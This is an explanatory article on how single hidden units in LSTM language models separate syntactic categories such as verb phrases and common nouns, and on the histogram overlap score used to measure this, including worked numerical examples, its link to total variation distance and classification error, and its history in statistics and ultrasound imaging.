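# Single-unit selectivity for syntactic categories in recurrent language models, and the histogram overlap score

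## Recurrent language models, hidden units and syntactic categories

A recurrent language model is a neural network that reads text one word at a time and, after each word, gives a probability to every word that could come next. Its only record of the text so far is a set of numbers that it carries from one word to the next. Each of these numbers is a hidden unit. Some units follow grammar, although nobody programmed them to. For example, a unit may have a high value throughout a verb phrase and a low value everywhere else. Okamoto, Uchiumi and Mochihashi (2018), in *Toward Understanding of How LSTMs Internally Represent Syntactic Information*, introduced the histogram overlap ratio, which measures how well a single unit separates the words inside a grammatical category from the words outside it. Shibata, Uchiumi and Mochihashi (2020), in *How LSTM Encodes Syntax*, used the measure again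 and extended the work to networks trained on plain text. There is disagreement about what a good score for a single unit means.

### Predicting the next word

Given the words "Thanks for all the", a language model assigns a probability to "fish" and to every other word in its vocabulary (the example is from *RNNs and LSTMs*, a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin, 2026). Training requires only running text. At each position, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word, which is about 0.69 for a probability of a half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. The training program then adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the average loss. Plain text doesn't mark nouns or verb phrases, so any grammar in the model's units is a by-product of learning to predict words.

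A recurrent network computes a new hidden vector at every word from the current word and the previous hidden vector, using the same weights at each step. In principle the vector can hold information from as far back as the first word, but in practice the simplest recurrent networks lose distant information. Jurafsky and Martin give the example "The flights the airline was canceling were full", where "were" must agree with "flights", five words earlier, even though the singular "airline" stands in between. They give two reasons for this failure. The same vector has to serve the present prediction and carry information for later ones, and the error signal that trains the weights tends to shrink to zero as it passes back through many steps.

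### The LSTM, one unit at a time

The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, splits those two jobs between two vectors. The cell state $c$ carries the memory, and the output vector $h$ feeds the prediction. Shibata and colleagues, who call $c$ the context vector, write the step at word $t$ as follows:

$$f_t = \sigma(A x_t)$$

$$u_t = \sigma(B x_t) \odot \tanh(C x_t)$$

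$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + u_t$$

$$h_t = \tanh(c_t) \odot \sigma(D x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is one long vector made by joining the numerical code of the current word (its embedding), the previous cell state, the previous output vector and a constant 1. The matrices $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ hold the weights that training adjusts. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, $\tanh$ squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1, and $\odot$ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. So the forget gate $f$ sets what share of each old value survives, and the update vector $u$ is what the network adds. A last layer turns $h_t$ into one score per vocabulary word, and a function called softmax rescales those scores into probabilities that sum to one. (In Jurafsky and Martin's version the gates do not receive the previous cell state. The line for $c_t$ is the same.)

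That line makes it possible to discuss a single unit. Coordinate 17 of the cell state changes only through coordinate 17 of $f$ and coordinate 17 of $u$, so three numbers per word describe its history. The unit still depends on the others, because its forget value and its update both depend on the whole of $x_t$, and therefore on every other unit one word earlier.

In this example, a unit starts at 0 and the network processes the sentence "Pierre Vinken will join the board." The numbers are invented, but Shibata and colleagues found the same general pattern in trained networks, with forget values mostly near 1 and some near 0, and updates near −1, 0 or 1. This is why cell-state values tend to bunch at whole numbers.

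| Word read | Forget gate f | Update u | Cell state c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pierre | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Vinken | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| will | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| join | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.92 |
| the | 0.99 | 0.02 | 1.92 |
| board | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.91 |
| . | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.04 |

At "join", the unit keeps 98 per cent of its old value of 0.98, leaving 0.96, and adds another 0.96. At "the" and "board", the value barely changes. At the full stop, the forget gate closes and erases the total.

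Such a record is harder to find in the output vector $h$, because $h$ also depends on the output gate, the last factor in its equation. If the gate is 0.95 on "join" and 0.05 on "the", this unit's output falls from 0.91 to 0.05 between the two words, while its cell state stays at 1.92. Shibata and colleagues saw something similar in a network that had read brackets along with words. The best single coordinate of $c$ rose almost linearly with bracket depth, while the same coordinate of $h$ was scattered. Most of what follows is therefore about $c$.

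Networks in this literature differ in size. Qian, Qiu and Huang (2016), in *Analyzing Linguistic Knowledge in Sequential Model of Sentence*, used 64 units in each vector, while Shibata and colleagues used 100, 200 or 1,000, depending on the vocabulary.

### Tags, phrases and depth

To compare a unit with grammar, a researcher needs a grammatical label for every word. The labels come from a treebank, a collection of sentences annotated with their structure. This structure is based on the observation that some groups of words behave as a single piece. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Context-Free Grammars and Constituency Parsing*, describe a noun phrase (NP) as a sequence of words around at least one noun, such as "three parties from Brooklyn". A verb phrase (VP) is a verb and the words that go with it, such as "leave Boston in the morning". Below the phrase level, each word has one part-of-speech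 tag.

The studies by Okamoto and Shibata use the Penn Treebank, which its makers built between 1989 and 1996. According to Taylor, Marcus and Santorini, in *The Penn Treebank*, a program proposed the tags and brackets and human annotators then corrected them. The first sentence of its Wall Street Journal section is about one Pierre Vinken, aged 61, who is joining a board, and Language Log's *The immortal Pierre Vinken* records how familiar he has become to people who process language by computer. Okamoto and colleagues use a shortened form of the sentence. With its word tags written in, it looks like this:

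```
(S (NP (NNP Pierre) (NNP Vinken))
   (VP (MD will)
       (VP (VB join)
           (NP (DT the) (NN board))))
   (. .))
```

S is the whole sentence, NNP a singular proper noun, MD a modal verb, VB a verb in its base form and DT a determiner. NN is a singular or mass common noun; plurals such as "years" are tagged NNS. The tag also depends a little on context. Taylor and colleagues mention that "one" is tagged NN when it is the head of a noun phrase and as a number otherwise.

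Each word gets its labels from the brackets. A word is inside a VP if at least one VP bracket encloses it, and its VP depth is the number of VP brackets that enclose it.

| Word | Tag | Inside an NP? | Inside a VP? | VP depth | Common noun (NN)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pierre | NNP | yes | no | 0 | no |
| Vinken | NNP | yes | no | 0 | no |
| will | MD | no | yes | 1 | no |
| join | VB | no | yes | 2 | no |
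| the | DT | yes | yes | 2 | no |
| board | NN | yes | yes | 2 | yes |
| . | . | no | no | 0 | no |

The invented unit follows the depth column. Its values round to 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 2 and 0.

Noun phrases (NP) and verb phrases (VP) can each contain phrases of their own type, so a unit might encode the yes/no label, the nesting depth, or some of both. The common-noun tag (NN) applies to a single word. As Okamoto and colleagues point out, it never nests, and the network needs no long memory to track it. For NN, there is therefore only the yes/no label to encode.

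These labels are conventions, and they have changed. In the treebank's first phase, the annotators left auxiliaries outside the verb phrase, so the VP in "was given" began at "given". Later they put "was" in an outer VP and the main verb in an inner one, which moved the auxiliary inside the verb phrase and changed the main verb's depth from 1 to 2. There is a smaller difference between two copies of the full Vinken sentence. The copy in the original format from UFAL, a linguistics institute in Prague, labels "61 years" as a noun phrase within the subject. The copy on Language Log uses a different label there, which lowers the NP depth of those two words by one. A unit whose activity matches the labels imperfectly may be tracking something that a different annotator would have accepted.

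There is also a mismatch in what each side has to go on. The annotator sees the whole sentence, and the network has only the words up to the present one. Qian and colleagues offered this as a possible explanation when they compared the depth of words in a syntax tree with the average activation of a network's units and found no strong correlation. (They averaged over units, so a single depth-tracking unit could easily have vanished in their figure.)

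Shibata and colleagues put the syntactic structure into the training text. They trained separate networks on five versions of the treebank: bare brackets alone, bare brackets with words, labelled brackets alone, labelled brackets with words, and words alone. In the 2018 report, "the board" becomes "(NP the board NP)" in the version with labelled brackets and words. The network treats "(NP" and "NP)" as separate vocabulary items, so it still has to learn which bracket closes which. But the labels help it a lot, because "(VP" marks the start of a verb phrase. The words it predicted were right 86 per cent of the time with labelled brackets in the text and 49 per cent of the time without any. A unit that tracks verb phrases is therefore less surprising in a network trained with labelled brackets than in one trained without them.

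### What selectivity means

A unit is selective for a category to the degree that its values on words in the category differ from its values on all other words. Qian and colleagues describe examples from an English LSTM. One unit in the output vector responded strongly to function words, including determiners such as "a", even when the researchers shuffled the sentence, which suggests that it responded to particular words. Another unit was active on prepositions in their ordinary use, as in "lives in the central area", but not on prepositions that belonged to the verb, as in "find out". The spelling of a preposition does not show which use it has, so this unit must draw on context. Many units had no pattern that the researchers could interpret.

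A unit's selectivity need not match a grammatical category. *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks* (2016) describes a unit, in a network trained to predict words, that responded most strongly to a mention of a vehicle followed by a verb of transportation. This pattern is defined partly by syntax and partly by subject matter.

Plots of a unit's values over a few sentences can mislead, so the measurement uses a whole corpus. The researcher runs the network over many sentences, records one unit's value at every word, and groups the values by label, such as inside or outside a VP. Each group gives a class-conditional histogram, a bar chart of how often each range of values occurs under that label. Dividing each histogram's counts by their total puts the two on the same scale, which matters when one label is much more common than the other. In these data,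 the more common VP label applies to about 70 per cent of words.

The invented unit has values of 0.98, 1.92, 1.92 and 1.91 inside the verb phrase and 0.01, 0.01 and 0.04 outside it. The two histograms do not overlap, and any cut-off between 0.04 and 0.98 sorts all seven words correctly. The only common noun (NN), "board", has a value of 1.91, while "join" and "the" have 1.92 and the remaining words have 0.98 or less, so no single cut-off isolates the noun. The unit is therefore perfectly selective for the verb phrase but nearly useless for a category inside it. The histogram overlap ratio is the share of area that the two normalized histograms have in common, from 0 for complete separation to 1 for none.

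Seven words and made-up values can't show how real networks behave, and researchers interpret the real histograms differently. Some think a single unit can be enough to represent a category, and that a low overlap, such as the one Shibata and colleagues report for common nouns, is good evidence that it does. Others think a category usually takes a small group of units, which fits the finding of *LSTMVis* (2016) that patterns of units switched on and off together separate noun phrases from verb phrases. Still others think that observation alone cannot reveal a unit's role, and that one has to remove or change the unit and see what the model can no longer do. They can cite *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019), which found two units that carried singular or plural from subject to verb but were crucial only when the subject and verb were far apart.

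## How the overlap of two activation histograms is calculated and what it means

The overlap ratio reduces a unit's behaviour over a whole corpus to one number per category.

### The calculation

1. Run the trained network over the corpus and save the cell state after every word.
2. Take one unit and ignore the rest.
3. Split its values into two lists, one for words with the label and one for words without it.
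4. Divide the range of values into bins, using the same bin edges for both lists.
5. Count the values in each bin, then divide each list's counts by that list's total, so that each histogram sums to 1.
6. In each bin, take the smaller of the two bars. The sum of these smaller bars is the overlap.

Steps 2 to 6 are then repeated for every other unit. Okamoto and colleagues did this for all 200 units of one network, plotted the 200 ratios in a separate histogram, and examined the unit with the lowest ratio. They point out that this unit is not necessarily the one whose values correlate best with nesting depth.

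In Python, with the cell states in an array `c` (one row per word, one column per unit) and the labels in a true/false array `inside`, the procedure is short:

```
overlap = []
for i in range(c.shape[1]):
    edges = np.linspace(c[:, i].min(), c[:, i].max(), 101)
    p, _ = np.histogram(c[inside, i], bins=edges)
    q, _ = np.histogram(c[~inside, i], bins=edges)
    overlap.append(np.minimum(p / p.sum(), q / q.sum()).sum())
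best = np.argmin(overlap)
```

Park (2020), in *Calculate distribution overlap by histogram*, follows the same steps in a small R function adapted from ultrasound researchers' code. Their code used 100 bins of fixed width, which is why there are 101 edges here, but Park's function varies the number of bins with the sample. Both histograms must use the same edges, as in step 4. Otherwise their third bars, for example, would cover different values, and comparing them would be meaningless.

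Here is an invented case, with 1,000 words and five bins. Of these words, 700 are inside a verb phrase and 300 are outside.

| Cell-state value | Words inside | Words outside | Share of inside | Share of outside | Smaller share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 to 0 | 14 | 120 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 70 | 105 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 126 | 45 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
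| 1 to 1.5 | 280 | 24 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 210 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.26 |

The overlap between the two histograms is 0.37. This unit's activation tends to be high inside verb phrases and low outside them, with a fair amount of overlap at intermediate values.

### Why each histogram has its own total

Step 5 removes the effect of how common the category is. Suppose a second corpus has 2,000 words, only 100 of them in the category, and the unit's activations have the same distribution within each class as before. The counts inside the category are 2, 10, 18, 40 and 30, and the counts outside are 760, 665, 285, 152 and 38. Dividing the inside counts by 100 and the outside counts by 1,900 gives the same shares as before, so the overlap is again 0.37.

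Without that division the result would be misleading. The smaller counts in the first corpus add up to 159, or 0.159 of all words. In the second corpus they add up to 100, or 0.05 of all words, although the unit itself hasn't changed. Raw counts can never overlap by more than the size of the smaller class, so every unit in the network, including one that ignores grammar altogether, would appear to separate a rare category well. (The 0.159 isn't useless, though. It turns out to be the answer to a different question, about errors in running text.)

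### Overlap and total variation distance

Write $p_k$ for the share of inside words in bin $k$ and $q_k$ for the share of outside words. The overlap is

$$O = \sum_k \min(p_k, q_k)$$

Pastore and Calcagnì (2019), in *Measuring Distribution Similarities Between Samples*, give the same definition for smooth curves, with an integral in place of the sum. They also give a second form, which follows from a fact about any two numbers: the smaller one equals half of their sum minus half of the gap between them,

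$$\min(a,b) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(a + b - |a-b|\right)$$

Apply this in every bin and add up. The $p_k$ sum to 1 and so do the $q_k$, which leaves

$$O = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|$$

Statisticians call the subtracted term the total variation distance. In the example, the differences add up to 1.26 and half of that is 0.63, so the overlap is 1 − 0.63 = 0.37.

The distance is also the largest difference between the two classes' shares that any selection of bins can produce. The top three bins hold 0.88 of the inside words and 0.25 of the outside words, a difference of 0.63. Adding either of the lower bins would shrink this difference, because outside words are more concentrated there, and so would dropping any of the top three. The full sum is halved because it counts the same surplus twice. Inside words have a surplus of 0.03 + 0.32 + 0.28 = 0.63 in the upper bins, and since both histograms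 have the same total, outside words have an equal surplus of 0.38 + 0.25 = 0.63 in the lower ones.

### Overlap and the best possible guess

Suppose words inside and outside verb phrases are equally common, and someone has to guess which kind a word is from the unit's value alone. The best policy is to guess the class with the taller bar in that value's bin. In the example, that means guessing "outside" for values below 0.5 and "inside" for values above.

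This policy goes wrong exactly where the shorter bars are. It misses the inside words in the two lowest bins, 0.12 of that class, and wrongly accepts the outside words in the three highest, 0.25 of theirs. Each class makes up half of the words, so the total error is half of 0.12 plus half of 0.25, or 0.185. The shorter bars are also what the overlap adds up, so in general

$$\text{balanced error} = \frac{O}{2}$$

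An overlap of 0 means no errors, and an overlap of 1 means an error rate of one half, the same as a coin toss. In *The Generalized Contrast-to-Noise Ratio*, Rodriguez-Molares, Rindal and colleagues (2019) derived the same relation for ultrasound images, where the two classes are the pixels inside and outside a lesion. They assume that the two regions have equal areas, which is equivalent to assuming that the two classes are equally common.

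This ideal guesser already knows both histograms. A real classifier has to estimate them from a sample, so it will usually do a little worse on new text.

Real text doesn't supply the two classes in equal numbers. If a share $\pi$ of the words is inside the category, each bar needs its class's weight before the comparison:

$$\text{error} = \sum_k \min\big(\pi\, p_k,\ (1-\pi)\, q_k\big)$$

*Decision Tree-Based Estimation of the Overlap of Two Probability Distributions* (Johno and Nakamoto, 2023) includes these weights in its analysis from the start. With 0.7 of the words inside and 0.3 outside, the five terms are 0.014, 0.070, 0.045, 0.024 and 0.006, and the error is 0.159. This equals the earlier sum of the smaller raw counts, 159 words in 1,000. Always guessing "inside" would be wrong for 0.30 of the words, so using the unit's activation removes a little under half of the errors.

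In the second corpus, the category covers only 5 per cent of words. Even in the highest bin, where the unit's evidence for "inside" is strongest, there are 30 inside words and 38 outside words. The best guess is therefore "outside" in every bin, and the error is 0.05, the same as always guessing "outside" without looking at the activation. The overlap is still 0.37 and the balanced error is still 0.185. A unit can carry information about a rare category without changing the best guess for any word.

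For this reason, accuracy on running text can't be calculated from the overlap without the two histograms themselves, but the overlap does limit the error. With shares of 0.7 and 0.3, each term in the weighted sum is between 0.3 and 0.7 times the smaller bar, so the error is between 0.3 and 0.7 times the overlap, and it can never exceed 0.30. For an overlap of 0.37, the error must be between 0.11 and 0.26. The actual error is 0.159, but a different pair of histograms with the same overlap could have a different error.

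### Units that need more than one cut-off

In the five-bin example, a single cut-off at 0.5 gives the best rule, but the definition of overlap doesn't require the best rule to be a single cut-off. The overlap is calculated bin by bin and doesn't depend on the order of the bins, so shuffling the rows of the table would leave it at 0.37. A unit can therefore have a low overlap even when no single cut-off works well.

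Consider another invented unit, whose value is near −1 or near 1 inside the category and near 0 outside it.

| Value near | Share of inside | Share of outside | Smaller share |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| −0.5 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The overlap is 0.14, so the best balanced error is 0.07. Reaching it takes two cut-offs, with the guesser saying "inside" at both ends and "outside" in the middle. With one cut-off, the best rule is to say "inside" at only one end. This captures 0.45 of the inside words and wrongly accepts 0.02 of the outside ones, for a balanced error of 0.285, about four times as high. The average value is 0 in both classes, so a score based on the difference between averages would be zero, the same as for a unit with no selectivity.

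Johno and Nakamoto prove that, for smooth curves that meet at finitely many points, the best rule places a cut-off at every point where the weighted curves cross, and any rule with fewer cut-offs has a higher error. In one of their two examples, the classes are bell curves of equal width centred at −1 and 1, and the class on the left is twice as common as the other. The weighted curves cross once, at 0.347, and the minimum error is 0.145. In the other example, the classes are equally common. One is an equal mixture of two bell curves centred at −1 and 1, which merge into a single broad peak, and the other is more concentrated around the middle. These curves cross twice, at −0.779 and 0.779, and the minimum error is 0.362. From their formulas, the best single cut-off in this case gives an error of about 0.431.

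Two histograms can have zero overlap even when no single value separates the classes, because one class can lie on both sides of the other. The wording in some applied work is therefore a little too strong. For example, *Optimized Coherence Masking Improves Ultrasound Imaging of Kidney Cysts* describes zero overlap as the existence of one intensity value that perfectly divides cyst from background. Such a value does guarantee zero overlap if the bins are fine enough.

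In an LSTM, cell-state values bunch at whole numbers, so each of the two histograms can have several peaks, and the taller bar may switch from one class to the other more than once. It is less clear whether the network can use such a pattern. Every gate applies an S-shaped function to a weighted sum of its inputs, so with the other inputs fixed, its value can only rise, or only fall, as one unit's value rises. A single gate therefore can't be high at both −1 and 1 but low at 0, although two gates together could produce that pattern. The overlap measures how much an ideal observer could learn about the class from the unit's value, which may be more than the network can use at its next step.

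### Stretching the scale

The overlap doesn't depend on the order of the values, so it doesn't depend on the spacing between them either. Pastore and Calcagnì cite a proof that the overlap stays the same under any smooth, strictly increasing transformation of the values. Such a transformation stretches or squeezes the horizontal axis in the same way for both curves, so the area they share doesn't change.

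Rodriguez-Molares and colleagues needed this property. The older measure in their field, the contrast-to-noise ratio, divides the difference between the two average brightnesses by a measure of their spread:

$$\text{CNR} = \frac{|\mu_i - \mu_o|}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_o^2}}$$

Passing the brightness values of one ultrasound image through an S-shaped curve, which adds no information, raised the contrast-to-noise ratio from 0.89 to 2.29. The best possible rate of correct detection, calculated from the overlap, stayed at 96.9 per cent.

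The same reasoning helps with the two LSTM vectors. The output $h$ is $\tanh(c)$ multiplied by the output gate. The $\tanh$ function is strictly increasing, so taken alone it can't change a unit's true overlap, however much it flattens the large values. If a unit separates verb phrases well in $c$ and poorly in $h$, the output gate is responsible, because its value varies from word to word. (This holds exactly for smooth curves. With histograms it holds only if the bin edges pass through $\tanh$ as well. Equal-width bins on the squeezed scale could merge a 2 with a 3.)

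A familiar shape gives some feeling for the size of these numbers. For two bell curves of equal width whose centres lie $d$ standard deviations apart, Pastore and Calcagnì give

$$O = 2\,\Phi(-d/2)$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies to the left of a point. An overlap of 0.37 corresponds to centres about 1.8 standard deviations apart, and an overlap of 0.28 to about 2.2.

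Using this formula in reverse, to calculate an overlap from averages and spreads, would be a mistake when the curves aren't bell-shaped. In Pastore and Calcagnì's example, which uses the exam scores of 59 female and 22 male students, the bell-curve formula gives an overlap of about 0.91, while a direct estimate from the scores gives 0.66. Some of that gap may be noise from the small sample. But a cell-state histogram with peaks at 0, 1 and 2 is even less like a bell curve than a set of exam scores, so only the direct calculation is safe.

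### Two readings of "ratio"

The discussion so far has taken the overlap to be the common area, but the two LSTM papers do not make clear whether this is what they mean. Okamoto and colleagues define the measure, in Japanese, as the proportion of the overlapping part of the two histograms. Shibata and colleagues define it as "the ratio of the overlap of the normalized histograms". Neither paper gives a formula, and neither definition specifies the denominator.

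If the denominator is the area of one normalized histogram, which is 1, the ratio is simply the common area, 0.37 in the five-bin example. But the denominator could also be the whole area that the two histograms cover between them. Two histograms of area 1 that share an area of 0.37 cover 2 − 0.37 = 1.63, and 0.37 / 1.63 is 0.23. Writing $J$ for this version,

$$J = \frac{O}{2 - O}$$

Both versions are in use. Pastore's *Estimation of Overlapping in Empirical Distributions* documents a software package that offers the common area as type 1 and the common area divided by the covered area as type 2. In one of the package's examples, one set of values is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and another from 0.5 to 1, so the second curve is twice as tall and half as wide. The common area is 0.5 and the covered area is 1.5, so type 1 gives 0.5 and type 2 gives 0.33.

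The two versions agree at 0 and at 1 and always rank units in the same order, so the version reported doesn't affect which unit scores lowest or whether a network separates nouns better than verb phrases. The implied error rate does depend on the version. The balanced error is half the reported number if that number is the common area, and $J/(1+J)$ if it is $J$.

| Reported ratio | Balanced error if it is the common area | Balanced error if it is common area over covered area |
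|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

In their network trained with labelled brackets and words, the lowest overlaps Shibata and colleagues give are 0.06 for common nouns and 0.28 for verb phrases. The noun unit is good under either reading. An ideal guesser using the verb-phrase unit would be wrong about one time in seven under one reading and more than one time in five under the other.

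The error rate is less certain at the real class frequencies, where about 70 per cent of words are inside a verb phrase. If the common area is 0.28, the error could be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.20, which is below the 0.30 error from always guessing "inside". If 0.28 is instead the share of the covered area that the two histograms have in common, the common area is about 0.44 and the error could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.30. At 0.30, the unit would not help to label running text.

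The common area is the more likely reading. Okamoto and colleagues also say they searched for the unit with the smallest "overlap area", and when each histogram has an area of 1, that area is already a proportion. The common area is also the older and more usual definition of overlap in statistics. This evidence is not conclusive, but the histograms' bar heights or the relevant line of the original code would settle the question. From here on, "overlap" means the common area.

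*Evaluation of commercially available point-of-care ultrasound for automated optic nerve sheath measurement* defines its separation score inconsistently. It gives the score as 1 minus half of the common area, but then explains that a score of 0 means identical distributions, which would score 0.5 under that formula. The formula gives the ideal guesser's rate of correct answers. The explanation fits a different score, 1 minus the whole common area.

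### Where the measure comes from

Neither Okamoto and colleagues nor Shibata and colleagues cite an earlier source for their ratio. Statisticians had known the common area for decades, but both groups may well have thought of the ratio independently, since it is a natural thing to compute from two histograms on the same axis.

Pastore and Calcagnì trace the idea of overlap to Gini and Livada and to Weitzman. Gini and Livada's work, which Pastore (2018), in *Overlapping*, lists as a contribution to a statistics meeting in Rome in January 1943, concerned the theory of "transvariazione". Weitzman (1970), in *Measures of overlap of income distributions of white and negro families*, compared the incomes of two groups of families in the United States. Many later papers call the area shared by two distributions Weitzman's overlapping coefficient. Income distributions for two groups of families have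 the same form as activation distributions for two groups of words.

Computer vision researchers have used the same sum for the opposite purpose, to find matches. Swain and Ballard (1991), in *Color Indexing*, wanted a robot to recognise familiar objects by their colours. They counted the pixels of each colour in an image and in a stored model of each object, then added up the smaller count for every colour. They called this method histogram intersection. A large overlap is desirable here because it suggests that the image and the model show the same thing. In a test with 32 images and 66 stored objects, the correct object scored highest for 29 images and second for the other three.

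Unlike the LSTM measure, Swain and Ballard's match score divides the intersection by the number of pixels in the model only, so the two histograms can have different totals, and swapping image and model can change the result. They chose this because an image often includes background that the model lacks, and those extra pixels shouldn't count against a match. They show that when the totals are equal, 1 minus this score is the sum of the absolute differences divided by twice the total. This is again the total variation distance, so in that case the match score and the overlap are the same quantity.

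The measure most similar to the LSTM overlap score is the generalized contrast-to-noise ratio of Rodriguez-Molares and colleagues, which is 1 minus the area shared by the distributions of pixel values in a lesion and in the background. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when an ideal observer could separate every lesion pixel from the background. *Deep learning methods hold promise for light fluence compensation*, a paper on imaging with light and sound, gives the version for histograms, which is 1 minus the sum of the smaller bar in each bin. The overlap score for a hidden unit is the same sum, without the subtraction from 1, calculated for words inside and outside a phrase instead of pixels inside and outside a lesion.

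## The case that one unit can separate a syntactic category

Qian and colleagues trained LSTMs on treebank sentences from 16 languages, including English, Hindi and Ancient Greek, without grammatical labels. Each vector had only 64 units, few enough to inspect by eye. The clearest cases of a single unit separating a syntactic category come from the English network's output vector. Unit 30 responded to determiners even in shuffled sentences, and unit 35 separated two uses of prepositions.

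To see how a unit behaved across the whole vocabulary, the researchers mapped the words so that those with similar embeddings sat close together. A word appears in large type if it is frequent and the unit's average activation on it is strong, so a determiner unit shows up as a few large determiners among many faint words. On these maps, some units in the output vector were selective for pronouns, prepositions or auxiliary verbs. One unit in the French network's forget gate and one in the Portuguese network's input gate were selective for determiners.

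The selective units seem to come from learning to predict the next word. A determiner unit's selectivity might instead come from the embeddings, because Qian and colleagues started from ready-made ones in which words with similar functions already lie close together, but two of their results are evidence against this. First, a preposition has the same embedding in both of its uses, so the embedding alone would not explain the behaviour of unit 35. Second, they trained an LSTM of the same size, with similar embeddings, to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative, and found no strong response to function words in any of its 64 output units.

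Most of this evidence is visual. Qian and colleagues did not give a selectivity score for unit 30 or unit 35, and the maps don't show how often unit 30 was high on words that weren't determiners. They did calculate correlations with the number of words read so far. Some units in the cell state tracked that number closely, but no unit in the output vector or the gates did. The stronger evidence for single units is therefore that at least some cell-state units can count words.

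### Five ways of writing a sentence

Okamoto and colleagues reported the first overlap scores for the single-unit view. They took about 49,000 sentences from the Wall Street Journal part of the Penn Treebank, dropped those with 200 or more tokens (a token is whatever the network reads in one step), and held out a tenth of the remaining 48,609 for testing. They wrote the sentences in four formats and trained a separate network on each. Shibata and colleagues named these formats and added a fifth, plain text. Every network had a single LSTM layer.

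| Format | "a nonexecutive director" in that format | Units per vector |
|---|---|---|
| Paren | `( ( ) ( ) ( ) )` | 100 |
| Paren+W | `( a nonexecutive director )` | 1,000 |
| Tag | `(NP (DT DT) (JJ JJ) (NN NN) NP)` | 200 |
| Tag+W | `(NP a nonexecutive director NP)` | 1,000 |
| Words | `a nonexecutive director` | 1,000 |

The Paren+W and Tag+W rows omit the brackets around single words, as Okamoto and colleagues did. Paren has a vocabulary of two tokens, apart from the sentence start and end markers, and Tag has 140. The formats that mix brackets with words have about 10,000. To keep the number that low, Okamoto and colleagues replaced every word that occurred six times or fewer with its part-of-speech tag, which affected 1.8 per cent of the running words.

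The bracketed formats are an easier test than plain text, but they are more useful for studying memory. A bracketed sentence ends exactly when every open bracket has been closed, so a network can predict the end only if it tracks the balance of open and closed brackets. Both teams found that the networks predicted the end almost perfectly in all four bracketed formats. Paren has no words that could help with the prediction, so the network's vectors must encode the balance, and the researchers could look for it there.

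### Why cell states gather at whole numbers

The whole-number peaks in a trained LSTM's cell state come from the shape of two functions. The update $u$ is the product of $\sigma(Bx)$ and $\tanh(Cx)$, and both $\sigma$ and $\tanh$ are steep near zero and almost flat further out. For inputs of −5 and 5, $\sigma$ gives 0.007 and 0.993, and $\tanh$ gives −0.9999 and 0.9999. If training makes the weights large enough that most inputs fall on the flat parts, the first factor is close to 0 or 1 and the second is close to −1 or 1, so the product is close to −1, 0 or 1. The forget gate is also a $\sigma$, so it too is close to 0 or 1. At each word, a unit therefore keeps or erases its old value, then adds about −1, 0 or 1.

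Shibata and colleagues saw this pattern in a network trained on plain text, so it doesn't depend on the brackets. They also checked whether rounding the updates to −1, 0 or 1, with cut-offs at −0.9 and 0.9, lost anything important. Before rounding, the words whose updates were most similar to those of "her" were "his", "my", "the", "its", "our", "your" and "their". After rounding, "'s" replaced "our" in this list.

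The steps add up to a whole number only if the forget gate is very close to 1. Over 100 tokens, a gate fixed at 0.99 would shrink a stored value by almost two thirds, while a gate fixed at 0.999 would shrink it by about a tenth. In the Paren network, the unit that best followed bracket depth finished near −2 in sentences of up to 100 tokens, whatever their length. Its forget gate must therefore have been closer to 0.999, or the network must have corrected its errors along the way.

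Narrow peaks matter for the overlap score because they can make two histograms easy to separate. Suppose the start of a verb phrase moves a unit from 0 to 1 and the end moves it back. The unit's value is then close to 1 for words inside the phrase and close to 0 for words outside, with very few values in between. Almost all the overlap comes from words for which the network set the unit to the wrong value.

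An LSTM's forget gate gives a reason to look at single units, because it multiplies each coordinate of the cell state by its own number. In some networks, one could rotate a vector so that each new coordinate mixes the old ones, then adjust the neighbouring weights to keep the network's predictions the same. The individual coordinates of such a vector would have no special status. The forget gate rules this out for the cell state. An LSTM could still spread a count over two units, but the two gates would have to stay open together and the two updates would have to be coordinated, so using one unit is simpler.

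### LSTM units as counters

Merrill (2019), in *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata*, worked out what an LSTM can do if the steps become exact. The method is to multiply all of a network's weights by a number $N$ and let $N$ grow without limit. Each unit of the cell state then follows the rule

$$c_t = a\,c_{t-1} + b, \qquad a \in \{0, 1\}, \quad b \in \{-1, 0, 1\}$$

where $a$ and $b$ can change from word to word. A unit that starts at 0 can reach at most two new values with each word, one above its previous maximum and one below its previous minimum. After $n$ words it has at most $2n + 1$ possible values, or 41 for a sentence of 20 words.

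In the same limit, a unit in a simple recurrent network can take only two values, −1 and 1. A unit in a GRU (a gated recurrent unit, a relative of the LSTM without a separate memory vector) can take three, −1, 0 and 1. No single unit in those networks can hold an open-ended count, but one could still hold a yes/no label, which needs only two values. Merrill's result is therefore a reason to expect depth units in LSTMs in particular, but it is less informative about units for categories that don't nest.

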